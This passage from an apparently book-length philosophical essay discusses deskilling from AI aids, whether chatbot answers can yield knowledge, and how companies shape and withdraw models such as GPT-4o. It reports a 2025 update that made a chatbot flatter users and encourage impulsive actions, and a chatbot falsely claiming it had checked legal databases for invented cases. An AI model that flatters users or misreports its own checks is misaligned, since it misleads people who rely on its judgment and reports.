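The clearest report of experts losing a skill comes from medicine. The AI involved was software that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel), not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises and criticises their results.

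The study counted only examinations done without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, when they were using it on some patients, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations without it. This is a fall of six points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

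Something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou notes that the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. He also doubts that people with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to the software pointing out growths might look less carefully when it is off, which would be bad for her patients but perhaps easy to reverse.

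A Norwegian trial gives some support to the idea that such a fall is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using the software, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after losing it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the before and after figures were nearly the same. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

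Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software on other patients. But the Norwegian trial is a weak test of what happens to experts who come to depend on AI. The software gave the experienced doctors in the trial no measurable benefit, so they had little reason to depend on it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. The loss is plausible, since people forget skills they stop practising, but one disputed study is weak evidence for it.

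### One skill or thinking in general

Some people fear a much broader loss, in which chatbot users become worse at thinking altogether. An MIT experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) added to this fear. According to Frankel, 54 volunteers wrote essays on questions such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. One group used only their own knowledge, another could use Google, and a third could use ChatGPT. Electrode caps recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the lowest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, and the group using only their own knowledge had the highest. The ChatGPT users later found it harder to quote from their essays.

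Critics object that lower brain activity need not mean less mental involvement. Kosmyna accepts this but cites the ChatGPT users' trouble with quoting their essays as further evidence. That trouble does suggest they were less involved in writing those essays, but people naturally find it hard to quote sentences they didn't compose, and the quoting test doesn't show whether the users could write the next essay alone. The sample is also small for a comparison of three groups. In follow-up work, volunteers who had first written an essay unaided kept high brain connectivity when they wrote a second version with ChatGPT, so thinking before opening the chatbot may make a difference.

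In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues take a more cautious view, based on a distinction between learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, and the basic cognitive abilities that support them all, such as attention and working memory. They expect that someone who hands a skill over to AI entirely will lose it or never acquire it. They are much less sure that the person's basic abilities will suffer, because these seem hard to change. For example, people who train on memory tasks get better at those tasks but not at thinking in general.

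The last step is weaker than it looks, because an ability that is hard to strengthen may still be easy to weaken. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect.

Their distinction also has no obvious place for persistence, which is neither a skill in one subject nor a capacity like working memory. Someone who lost the willingness to keep trying would do worse at almost everything. If the higher skip rates that Liu and colleagues found lasted, they would matter more than a few wrong answers on fraction problems. Cash and colleagues list the effect of AI on people's disposition to think as an open question.

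Surveys don't resolve the matter. Frankel describes Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which those aged 17 to 25 relied more on AI than those over 46 and scored about 45 per cent lower on critical thinking. Age alone could explain much of that gap. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates, in which those who used AI more rated their own analytical skills higher. Nobody tested the students without AI, so their ratings may reflect confidence as much as skill.

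### Gains that outlast the tool

The most impressive evidence that people can learn from a machine comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and professionals soon began studying with programs that no human could beat. Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and new moves became more closely associated with good play.

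Players cannot consult a program during a tournament, so this improvement was their own. The study was observational, and some of the gain may come from memorised openings, but players can use those without the program. For these players, a Go program is a complementary artefact, even though Krakauer classed machine-learning systems in general as competitive. Go programs are not language models, however. They choose moves and estimate who is winning, but players have to work out the reasons themselves, and professionals have unusually strong motives to do so.

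There is less evidence for chatbots, and it comes from shorter studies. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given no help. A gain over no help is easier to achieve than the gain Bastani and colleagues were looking for, since their students without AI had a textbook.

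Two further studies from 2025, which Cash and colleagues cite as preliminary, suggest that people can do better after using a model, even once they no longer have it. In one, people used the model as a collaborator that gave them feedback, and in the other, they used its writing as an example to imitate. The title of the writing study says that AI can improve skill "despite reducing effort". If that is right, less effort does not always mean less learning, which is another reason not to treat low brain activity as a harm in itself.

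Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past records of six doctors. Those who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally, but six doctors are too few to show that the software was the reason.

Ilse could use her arrangement of points the way the Go players use a program's moves. She would cover part of it, try to complete it herself, and look for the reason if her version failed. This would take longer than reading the chatbot's explanation, but she could still do it after losing access to the chatbot.

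### Mistaking help for knowledge

Users who have learned little from working with a model may not realize it. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just looked up explanations on the internet rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated topics. They had learned nothing about those topics from their searches, so they seem to have mistaken easy access to information for knowledge of it.

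People can also mistake what they read in a record for what they remember. Frankel describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. A chatbot's summary of an earlier conversation could similarly mislead Ilse about what she had worked out for herself.

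The Turkish students made a different mistake by overrating how much they had learned. Those who had practised with GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had practised with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better but had not. A student who judges by how well the practice went would have no reason to change how she uses the chatbot.

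Some users do notice that they have learned less. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had AI reported learning less than those without it, and they were right. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people researched a topic with either a chatbot or Google and then gave advice without either. The chatbot users learned less and gave less helpful advice, but they also felt less ownership of what they knew. Cash and colleagues also leave open whether people mistake a model's output for their own thinking. Ilse can close the chatbot and try to explain the arrangement to a friend, instead of relying on her own impression of how well she understands it.

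### An injury, a lost aid or a missed lesson

Suppose Ilse works on her thesis with a chatbot every day for a year and loses access to it a week before the examination. She solves fewer problems than she did the week before, and fewer than Tomas, a fellow student who started at the same level and never used one.

If a chatbot had become part of a user's mind, losing it is like an injury. She has lost something she thinks with, as Otto would if someone took the notebook he uses as his memory, and whoever took the chatbot away may have wronged her. On this view, it would be unfair to say that her ability was never real, just as it would be unfair to say that of someone who lost an ability after a stroke.

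A defender of the embedded view would say that Ilse has lost an aid but her mind is intact. On this view, losing the aid is enough to explain why she does worse than last week, just as a swimmer is slower without fins. Her falling behind Tomas needs a further explanation, and the obvious one is that he spent the year practising what she handed over to the model.

Ilse's teacher would call this a failure to learn, because Ilse didn't lose anything she had ever been able to do herself. The same description fits the Turkish students well, since they were still learning the mathematics when they got the chatbot. But the Polish doctors had been able to find adenomas for decades before the software arrived. If their decline was real, they lost an ability of their own, whichever theory of the mind is right.

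Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis might reply that testing Ilse without the chatbot is as pointless as testing Inga without part of her brain. Krakauer's complaint about competitive artefacts would then apply to any organ, since nobody who loses an organ is better off for having had it. But Ilse can lose the chatbot much more easily than Inga can lose part of her brain, for example by missing a subscription payment, so she has reason to care what she can do without it even if it is part of her mind.

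The descriptions also suggest different remedies. Giving Ilse her account back would repair the injury or replace the aid, but she could still not explain her arrangement to an examiner with her laptop closed.

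## Whether a user can know something on a model's word

An examiner could also ask Ilse how she knows that a claim in her thesis is true. Most of what anyone knows came from other people or instruments. We learn our date of birth from our parents and the time from a clock. "The chatbot told me" may therefore be a better answer than it sounds.

A belief can be true without being knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief but doesn't know the time. Philosophers disagree about what such a belief lacks, and their answers have different implications for beliefs that users get from chatbots.

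Suppose a chatbot correctly tells Ilse that her two medicines are safe together, and she believes it without checking. Mara, a trainee pharmacist, takes the same medicines and gets the same reply, but she looks up how the body breaks down each drug. She finds that neither interferes with the other and that the only side effect they share is mild drowsiness. Mara knows that the medicines are safe together, because her check would justify the belief even if she had never asked the chatbot. Ilse has only the chatbot's word, and whether that is enough for her to know it depends on whether the chatbot is more like a thermometer, a speaker or a part of her own mind.

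### A reading from an instrument

People can learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though it doesn't mean anything by the number it shows. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) compares three philosophers' accounts of how people learn from instruments. Keith Lehrer thinks the user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy and be able to defend this against objections. Ernest Sosa thinks her reason for trusting it comes from using it and repeatedly finding it right. Alan Millar stresses her ability to recognise what a reading indicates. For example, a driver can tell from the gauge that the tank is half full, because the fuel level moves the needle.

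Whichever of them is right, the instrument has to be accurate about the kind of thing the user is asking, and a chatbot's overall score can hide poor accuracy on some kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 per cent of questions about pairs of medicines correctly, and nine out of ten questions are about common pairs. If it gets 98 per cent of the common pairs right, it gets only 68 per cent of the others right. A program can also score well even though nobody could learn anything from its answers. If 90 of every 100 pairs are safe, a program that always answered "safe" would be right 90 per cent of the time.

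In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) thinks it makes no sense to state a single error rate for a chatbot. The rate depends on the product, the topic and the wording of the prompt. Chatbots are also "moving targets" because developers keep adjusting them. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the developers may have fixed only that answer.

Ilse might try to estimate the rate herself by asking about things she already knows, which Magnus calls calibration. This works with most sources, because it would be a coincidence if a source stopped being reliable exactly where her own knowledge ran out. But in 2023 ChatGPT could give a fairly good account of the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science, and then get the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis wrong. It once credited that thesis to James,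 Popper and Lewis, although the thesis is named after James, Rudner and Douglas. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but even the best ones that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 were less reliable across close variants of a question than on a single try.

Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer doesn't help much either. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. The cases didn't exist, and a judge fined two lawyers for citing them.

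Magnus also argues that a chatbot models only what people say, not the world, so it could never be an authority. That claim is hard to maintain now that language models prove new theorems. His point about error rates doesn't depend on this argument.

A model could meet the standard for an instrument if a company froze one version, tested it on thousands of pairs of medicines, including rare ones, and published the results. The chatbot on Ilse's phone comes with no such results. So if knowing requires a good reason to think the chatbot is accurate about medicines like hers, she doesn't know that hers are safe together.

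Some philosophers require only that a source be reliable, whether or not its user can show that it is. For example, a child can learn the time from a good watch without knowing anything about watches. On this view, Ilse does know if the chatbot is reliable about pairs like hers, but she has no way of telling that she knows.

### A speaker who answers for the claim

Ilse might need less evidence if the chatbot were more like a person. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises an argument by the philosopher Billy Wheeler, who says we always need positive reasons to trust a watch, but can usually believe what people tell us as long as nothing counts against it. Wheeler thinks we can believe some robots on the same basis as people.

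Testimony means learning something because someone who vouches for it says so. According to Freiman, most philosophers think only a person can testify, because a testifier must intend to tell us something, be answerable for its truth, and be the sort of thing we can trust.

Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's output gives us no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that someone who asserts something commits herself to defending the claim and to acting on what follows from it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it if she has no idea that she should now run. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment, so if we cannot hold machines responsible, as nearly everyone who has considered the matter thinks, machines cannot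 assert anything.

Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion goes a little too far. They compare AI outputs to the squawks of Brandom's imagined parrot, which reliably says "That is red" when it sees something red. They grant that someone who has watched a machine get things right over time can draw conclusions from its output. But then the output is already evidence, as a thermometer reading is, even though nobody has asserted it. Their argument is more convincing about who has to defend a conclusion drawn from the output. If Ilse's doctor asks why she believes that the medicines are safe together and she answers "the machine said so", she has excused her belief without justifying it.

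The person who vouches doesn't have to explain how the machine works. Sparrow and Flenady think it can be enough that she has observed its reliability and that her peers respect her judgment. A hospital pharmacist who had tested the chatbot could therefore vouch for its answers about common medicines, and Ilse could then know what it tells her about them. A company that prints a warning below the chat that its product can make mistakes has not vouched for its answers.

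In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. A model straight from pretraining fails the first. Later training for correctness may give a model's output that function, but they think such a model still fails the second. Ilse can close her account, but the chatbot doesn't lose standing with her the way a friend who misled her would. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) is more open to machine assertion. It starts from how children learn to assert, proposes a category of "proto-assertion" for their early attempts, and treats certain chatbots as similar borderline cases.

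Most researchers who see that nobody takes responsibility for a chatbot's words attribute them to its owner. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that users cannot make sense of the conversation unless they attribute the words to the chatbot itself. That may be how people follow a conversation, but they can attribute words to a speaker without holding the speaker responsible for them, as a theater audience does with Hamlet.

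### Said by no one

The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, posted by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong in 2025, starts from what readers want. It mainly criticizes people who publish a model's text as if a person had written it.

TsviBT imagines two people who think in quite different ways but publish identical texts. Readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words, and how they should respond depends on that thinking, even though the words are all they have.

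Users also can't check most of what other people tell them, such as expert opinions and personal stories, so they have to take them as assertions. Someone who asserts something implies that she has good reason to believe it and that she will answer questions and keep thinking about it, and she stakes some of her reputation on it. People remember who was right about what, and may trust one friend about mathematics and another about people. They also trace claims back to their source. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, it matters whether they both got this from Eve.

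According to TsviBT, nobody keeps investigating a claim that a model makes or loses credit when it turns out to be false, and the model's text is a summary of near-consensus without sources. TsviBT concludes that a sentence from a model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason" and cannot do the job of human testimony.

TsviBT adds that even if models have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who publishes it. This weaker claim is very hard to dispute. If Ilse posted the chatbot's reply in a patients' forum as her own view, other patients might take it as evidence that she had taken both medicines and felt fine.

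A reader's comment below the essay compares two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeating a simple calculation brings every positive whole number down to 1. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model had produced both, the number would be worth just as much, since anyone could check it, but the accounts would be worth nothing. So the argument is strongest for claims that readers can only take on trust. Ilse's answer falls in between, because she can't check it but a pharmacist can, and its truth doesn't depend on anyone having witnessed an event.

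Another commenter pointed out that hiring a ghostwriter raises nearly the same problem. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from people signing text they haven't thought through, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Others disputed the claim that nobody investigates, and one described GPT-5 writing code for a scientific task and correcting itself. TsviBT replied that the essay meant investigation that leads to new and interesting concepts. That reply is much weaker now, because a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has since introduced a code that a specialist called completely new.

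Plato complained that readers cannot question a written text. The same complaint about a model's text is weaker, because a chatbot replies to follow-up questions. But if Ilse objects and the chatbot changes its answer, she can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or just agreed with her.

### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Philosophers who accept testimony from machines say a source doesn't have to know what it passes on. In Jennifer Lackey's example, Stella, a creationist teacher, teaches evolution accurately from good sources. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge of evolution from her, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, argues that a reliable medical chatbot is in the same position. It has no beliefs, but the user still gets accurate information from a competent source.

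Baggio's example is Tom, who has had muscle weakness and pain for more than five years. His partner gives a chatbot his symptoms, scans and medical history. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and an antibody test that could confirm it. The diagnosis is right, and because the specialists had missed it, Baggio concludes that the chatbot produced new knowledge. Before the test, though, Tom's doctors seem to have had only a very good suggestion. The case is better evidence for using a chatbot to find answers that people can then check than for Baggio's conclusion.

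Stella's case shows that a source can lack the belief it passes on. It is less useful on answerability, because she is an adult who could lose her job, in a school that can inspect her lessons. Baggio replies that we can judge something by how well it does its job without blaming it for failure. On this view, a chatbot testifies well if it reliably gives accurate information, just as a heart is a good one if it reliably pumps blood. But a thermometer can be good or bad in the same way. The comparison counts chatbots as speakers by removing most of what distinguished speakers from instruments, and Ilse again needs a chatbot that is reliable about her kind of question.

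According to Freiman, Christopher Green counts beliefs that come from machines as testimony too, because they can have the same content as beliefs that come from people, draw on the same abilities in the hearer, and feel the same to her. Freiman thinks this would blur the line between human and non-human agents, and proposes a separate category of technology-based beliefs, which come from a non-human source but in the form of sentences. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, would sort them by whether the user regards the system as a speaker or as an instrument. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends treating AI systems as if they were testifiers, without changing what "testimony" means. These proposals may help philosophers use their terms consistently, but they don't help Ilse decide whether to believe the reply, because how she regards the system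 doesn't change how reliable it is.

### An ability that includes the model

Reliability may not be enough for knowledge. In one thought experiment, a man called Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that shows random numbers, while someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating to match. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because his success doesn't come from any ability of his own. Virtue reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, holds that a person knows something only if she gets it right through her own cognitive ability.

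Michael Wheeler notes in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* that philosophers who hold such views usually place the ability inside the head. Pritchard argues in *Extended Virtue Epistemology* that they don't have to, and that a process that runs partly through a device can give the device's user knowledge if she has integrated it into her cognitive character, the settled abilities through which she forms her beliefs. Pritchard sees limits to how far intellectual virtue can extend. But according to a review of the collection *Extended Epistemology*, he thinks knowledge requires only cognitive ability, which is less demanding than intellectual virtue.

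Orestis Palermos and Adam Carter have worked on the same idea. A user who had integrated a model wouldn't need to check every answer, but would notice when something was wrong with its answers and respond. People similarly don't check everything they see, but they notice when their eyes mislead them, for instance when a straight stick looks bent in water.

Critics doubt that meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind is enough for knowledge, because the conditions include accepting information automatically, which leaves little room for scrutiny. Smart and Clowes report that the philosopher Lukas Schwengerer resolves this conflict by revising the theory so that integration between a person and a tool has several dimensions. Clark says instead that people can monitor a source without consciously attending to it.

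Monitoring, whether conscious or not, requires feedback. A programmer who has used one model for a year has seen its code run or crash hundreds of times, and may have a good sense of when to doubt it. When she accepts a correct answer because of that sense, her own ability has helped her get it right. Ilse has asked about medicines only once, so she has no such sense, and Jones and colleagues found that people who never learn the right answers keep trusting a model that has misled them. On this account, Ilse doesn't know that her medicines are safe to take together, however reliable the chatbot is, whereas Mara knows it from her own knowledge of pharmacology.

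### Knowing that, and understanding why

Suppose Mara tells Ilse what she found. Ilse now knows that the medicines are safe together, because Mara has checked and takes responsibility for what she says, but Ilse still doesn't understand why they are safe.

According to Baggio, to understand something a person must take in a correct explanation, connect it with the rest of what she thinks, and be able to use it. If believing the explanation were enough, a program whose explanations were too complex to follow would give understanding to anyone who believed them. Ilse could learn from the chatbot that neither medicine affects how the body breaks down the other, and repeat this to her doctor. But if the doctor replaced one of the medicines, Mara could say whether the explanation still held, and Ilse couldn't.

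This is so whether the chatbot is an instrument, a speaker or part of Ilse's own ability, because even a perfectly reliable answer doesn't let her work out the next case. But unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can help by giving reasons and answering questions about them. Some philosophers think a speaker can pass on understanding only if she has it herself. Baggio disagrees, citing a science teacher who explains climate change well to her pupils while privately denying that people cause it. If Baggio is right, a chatbot without understanding could still help Ilse to understand, provided she learned enough pharmacology to use its explanations.

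People can also have a good check on a claim without understanding why it is true, as Aaronson did with the proof of his own conjecture. Lean, which comes close to an ideal instrument, had checked the proof, and the experts who had read it vouched for it. He could therefore know that the conjecture was true without the understanding that most mathematicians want from a proof.

### The man who placed the stones

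When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, an employee of its maker, DeepMind, placed its stones on the board. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether this man had become able to play Go better than the world champion. Nyholm supposes that the man barely knew the game, though the real operator, Aja Huang, was a strong amateur who had helped write the program. In another version, the man hears the moves through a hidden earbud, and Lee thinks he is facing a brilliant opponent.

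If AlphaGo extended the man's mind, his mind had a new ability. But by Vold's standard, AlphaGo works too independently to extend his mind, and Nyholm reports that Chalmers has a similar doubt about ChatGPT. Nyholm therefore suggests that the man has become artificially intelligent, meaning that he behaves as if he had an intelligence he lacks.

That describes how he looks to Lee, but it doesn't make him any better at Go. Unlike the professionals who studied with Go programs, he couldn't say why a move was good, and without the earbud he would play like a beginner. Nyholm finds enhancement more plausible for groups, and the man and the program together did play at a higher level than Lee.

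Nyholm also considers whether the man deserves praise. People usually earn praise through special effort, talent, sacrifice or some other excellence, and passing on a program's moves takes none of these. Calvisius Sabinus, the Roman in Wheeler's title, had the same problem. According to Seneca, he was a rich man with a terrible memory who bought slaves who knew the Greek poets by heart, and he believed he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. A guest mocked this belief by advising the frail Sabinus to take up wrestling because his slaves were so fit.

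Someone who copies a problem from a list into a model and gets back a proof is in much the same position as the man with the stones. If Lean accepts the proof, and she has made sure that the formal statement is the right one, she knows that the theorem is true. She is no better at proving theorems than before, and she deserves little credit for this proof. But even if knowledge requires some credit, a little can be enough. A visitor who asks a passer-by the way to the station then knows where it is, although the passer-by deserves most of the credit and she deserves only a little for asking someone sensible.

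Many people who prompt a model do more than this. They may formulate the problem themselves, notice that the model has proved something weaker, or insist that it keep looking, as the Anthropic researcher did with AES. This takes judgment or persistence, and they deserve credit for it. Ilse can fairly claim in her thesis that she chose her problem and wrote the program that checks the arrangement, but if she claims she found the arrangement, she is doing what the man with the earbud did to Lee.

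## Who controls the model and who answers for its output

A company trains the model behind Ilse's chatbot, can change it while people are using it, and can withdraw it. She depends on that company much as someone who only places a Go program's stones depends on the people who built the program, who decide how it plays. Calling a language model external intelligence "for its users" suggests that it serves only their purposes, as Otto's notebook serves his. But Otto owns his notebook, only he writes in it, and it has no aims.

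### What the company decides

A company first decides which answers to reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight it gives to each of these shapes how the model behaves. Suppose a frank comment on Ilse's thesis chapter scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for being liked, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has weight w and liking has weight 1 − w, the frank comment gets the higher total only if

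0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w), or w > 0.625

These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could unintentionally train a model to flatter people just by giving a little too much weight to what users like.

The company also writes instructions that users don't normally see. OpenAI's study mode, launched in July 2025, asks students guiding questions. According to the company's *ChatGPT release notes*, it ran on such instructions and could behave inconsistently. Hidden instructions can help users, as when they made GPT Tutor give the Turkish students hints, or harm them, as when they made Shaw and Nave's chatbot give wrong answers.

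A company can change the model behind a product many times without changing the product's name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. In autumn 2025, the company was also moving conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model it thought would handle them better, though users could ask which model was answering.

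Personalisation lets the company influence what the model takes into account about each user. Since October 2025, ChatGPT's software has been able to rank a user's saved memories by factors such as how recent they are and how often the user returns to the topic, and to move lower-ranked ones into the background. A medicine that a user mentioned once in March could easily drop out of view by June, though the user can inspect and change the ranking. A year later, OpenAI began testing a feature in its coding product, Codex, that suggests the user's next message, so the company's software proposes the question as well as the answer. The feature is on by default for those who have it, and they press a key to accept a suggestion.

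The company also stores the conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI let users lock selected chats behind a PIN, but locking a chat doesn't affect how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI may use it to improve its models. Ilse can turn memory off, choose a tone and write standing instructions. These controls are useful, but the company provides them and can change them.

### A weekend of flattery

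On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which reached all ChatGPT users by the next day. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

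OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT‑4o update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and conceded that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

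Suppose Ilse had asked that Saturday whether to give up her thesis and start a company, and the chatbot had called it a brave decision. If the model was part of her thinking, her judgment had got worse since Wednesday although nothing had happened to her. She had no reason to suspect this, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. If someone put a false address in Otto's notebook, he would find out when he reached the wrong street, but Ilse could easily have taken the flattery as a sign that her plan was good.

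A user who holds the embedded view would say she used a faulty product for a few days. That is accurate enough, but it shouldn't make the fault seem minor. The repair also depended on OpenAI's power to change everyone's model overnight, so a user who wants such mistakes fixed quickly can't also want the company to leave her model alone.

### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's notice that old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Consumers got no transition period, but software developers could still pay to use GPT-4o through their own programs. One user wrote that they had relied on GPT-4o for creative work and emotional nuance, and that the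 change affected "my ability to work and create the way I'm used to".

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying users, and by 12 August they all had it. He also promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would retire the model on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is probably several hundred thousand people, because the product has several hundred million users. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep it inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

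A tool may still count as part of someone's mind despite a brief outage, but the removal of GPT-4o was a different kind of interruption. On the extended view, a person who thought with GPT-4o lost part of her mind on 7 August, when another model began answering in the same conversation. She got that part back within days if she paid for a subscription, then lost it for good six months later. Nobody would let a company do this to a person's memory. Either the company seriously wronged these users, or most of them were never as closely joined to the model as the extended view requires. The complaint Willison quotes fits both readings, since a pianist would also say that losing her piano affected her ability to play.

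Keeping the old model indefinitely might not have been good for these users either. A few days before the launch, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor, found the case ethically complicated. The company had good reason to be more careful with advice about users' lives, but someone who already relied on that advice could suffer from losing it suddenly. Even if the model had only been a tool, a company would owe these users at least proper notice and a period with both models, so that they could find out what the new one did differently.

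### The charge of colonization

In their 2026 paper on System 0, the layer of AI that selects information before a person starts to think, Ganapini and colleagues argue that AI can act as a "cognitive colonizer", so that a company's aims affect people's thinking as well as their tools. They are comparing AI to a colonial power, which installs its own rules in a territory so that local practices serve outside interests. The inhabitants may come to experience those practices as their own.

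They set four conditions for calling something cognitive colonization. First, a person has made the system part of how she thinks and takes the resulting judgments as her own. Second, other people set the system's goals. Third, she cannot see those goals at work when she uses the system. Fourth, she would reject the results if she thought about them.

Colonization differs from deferring to a doctor, because a patient knows whose opinion she is accepting, and from ordinary manipulation, in which someone pushes from outside. Ganapini and colleagues conclude that telling people to be vigilant won't be enough, since a colonized person has no outside authority to question. They describe colonization as a theoretical construct with proposed signs, which researchers have not yet cleanly isolated.

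The April 2025 update only partly fits the description of colonization. OpenAI chose the reward signals, and users could not see them. But people noticed the flattery within days and complained. The aim was also partly their own, because one of the signals came from their thumbs-up ratings. They had rewarded answers that felt good and got more of them than they wanted. The update meets the condition that a person would reject the results on reflection, but it looks more like being sold too much sugar than being colonized. A slight bias towards one company's products, repeated over thousands of answers, would fit the description much better and be harder for users to notice.

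Ganapini and colleagues also claim that engagement dominates the design of these systems and favours comfort over the friction people need in order to learn. That is too sweeping, because OpenAI says it also rewards correctness and safety, and its mistake in April was to give approval too much weight. Still, a company that earns more when people return has an ongoing incentive to repeat that mistake.

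One reply is that outsiders have always shaped how people think. People don't choose their first language, which comes with other people's distinctions and prejudices. Schools teach children what officials have selected, before the children are old enough to judge it. Newspaper editors influence what their readers worry about. If people are colonized whenever they think in ways that serve aims they didn't choose, then everyone has been colonized since childhood.

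Ganapini and colleagues answer that language and culture have agendas too, but that people can in principle inspect them. They also repeat co-author Riva's earlier point that newspapers don't adapt to each reader. The point about inspection is weaker, because a six-year-old cannot inspect the curriculum and few adults notice the assumptions built into their own language. OpenAI, for its part, published a fairly detailed account of what had gone wrong.

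The speed of change is a clearer difference. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people in two days, and no one can change English that quickly. If a ministry rewrites a history textbook, parents can compare the old and new editions. But two ChatGPT users who compare answers can't easily tell whether a difference comes from their prompts, their saved memories, chance or something the company did. These are good reasons to require companies to announce changes and let outsiders test their models, whether or not System 0 is part of anyone's mind.

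### A delusion with a partner

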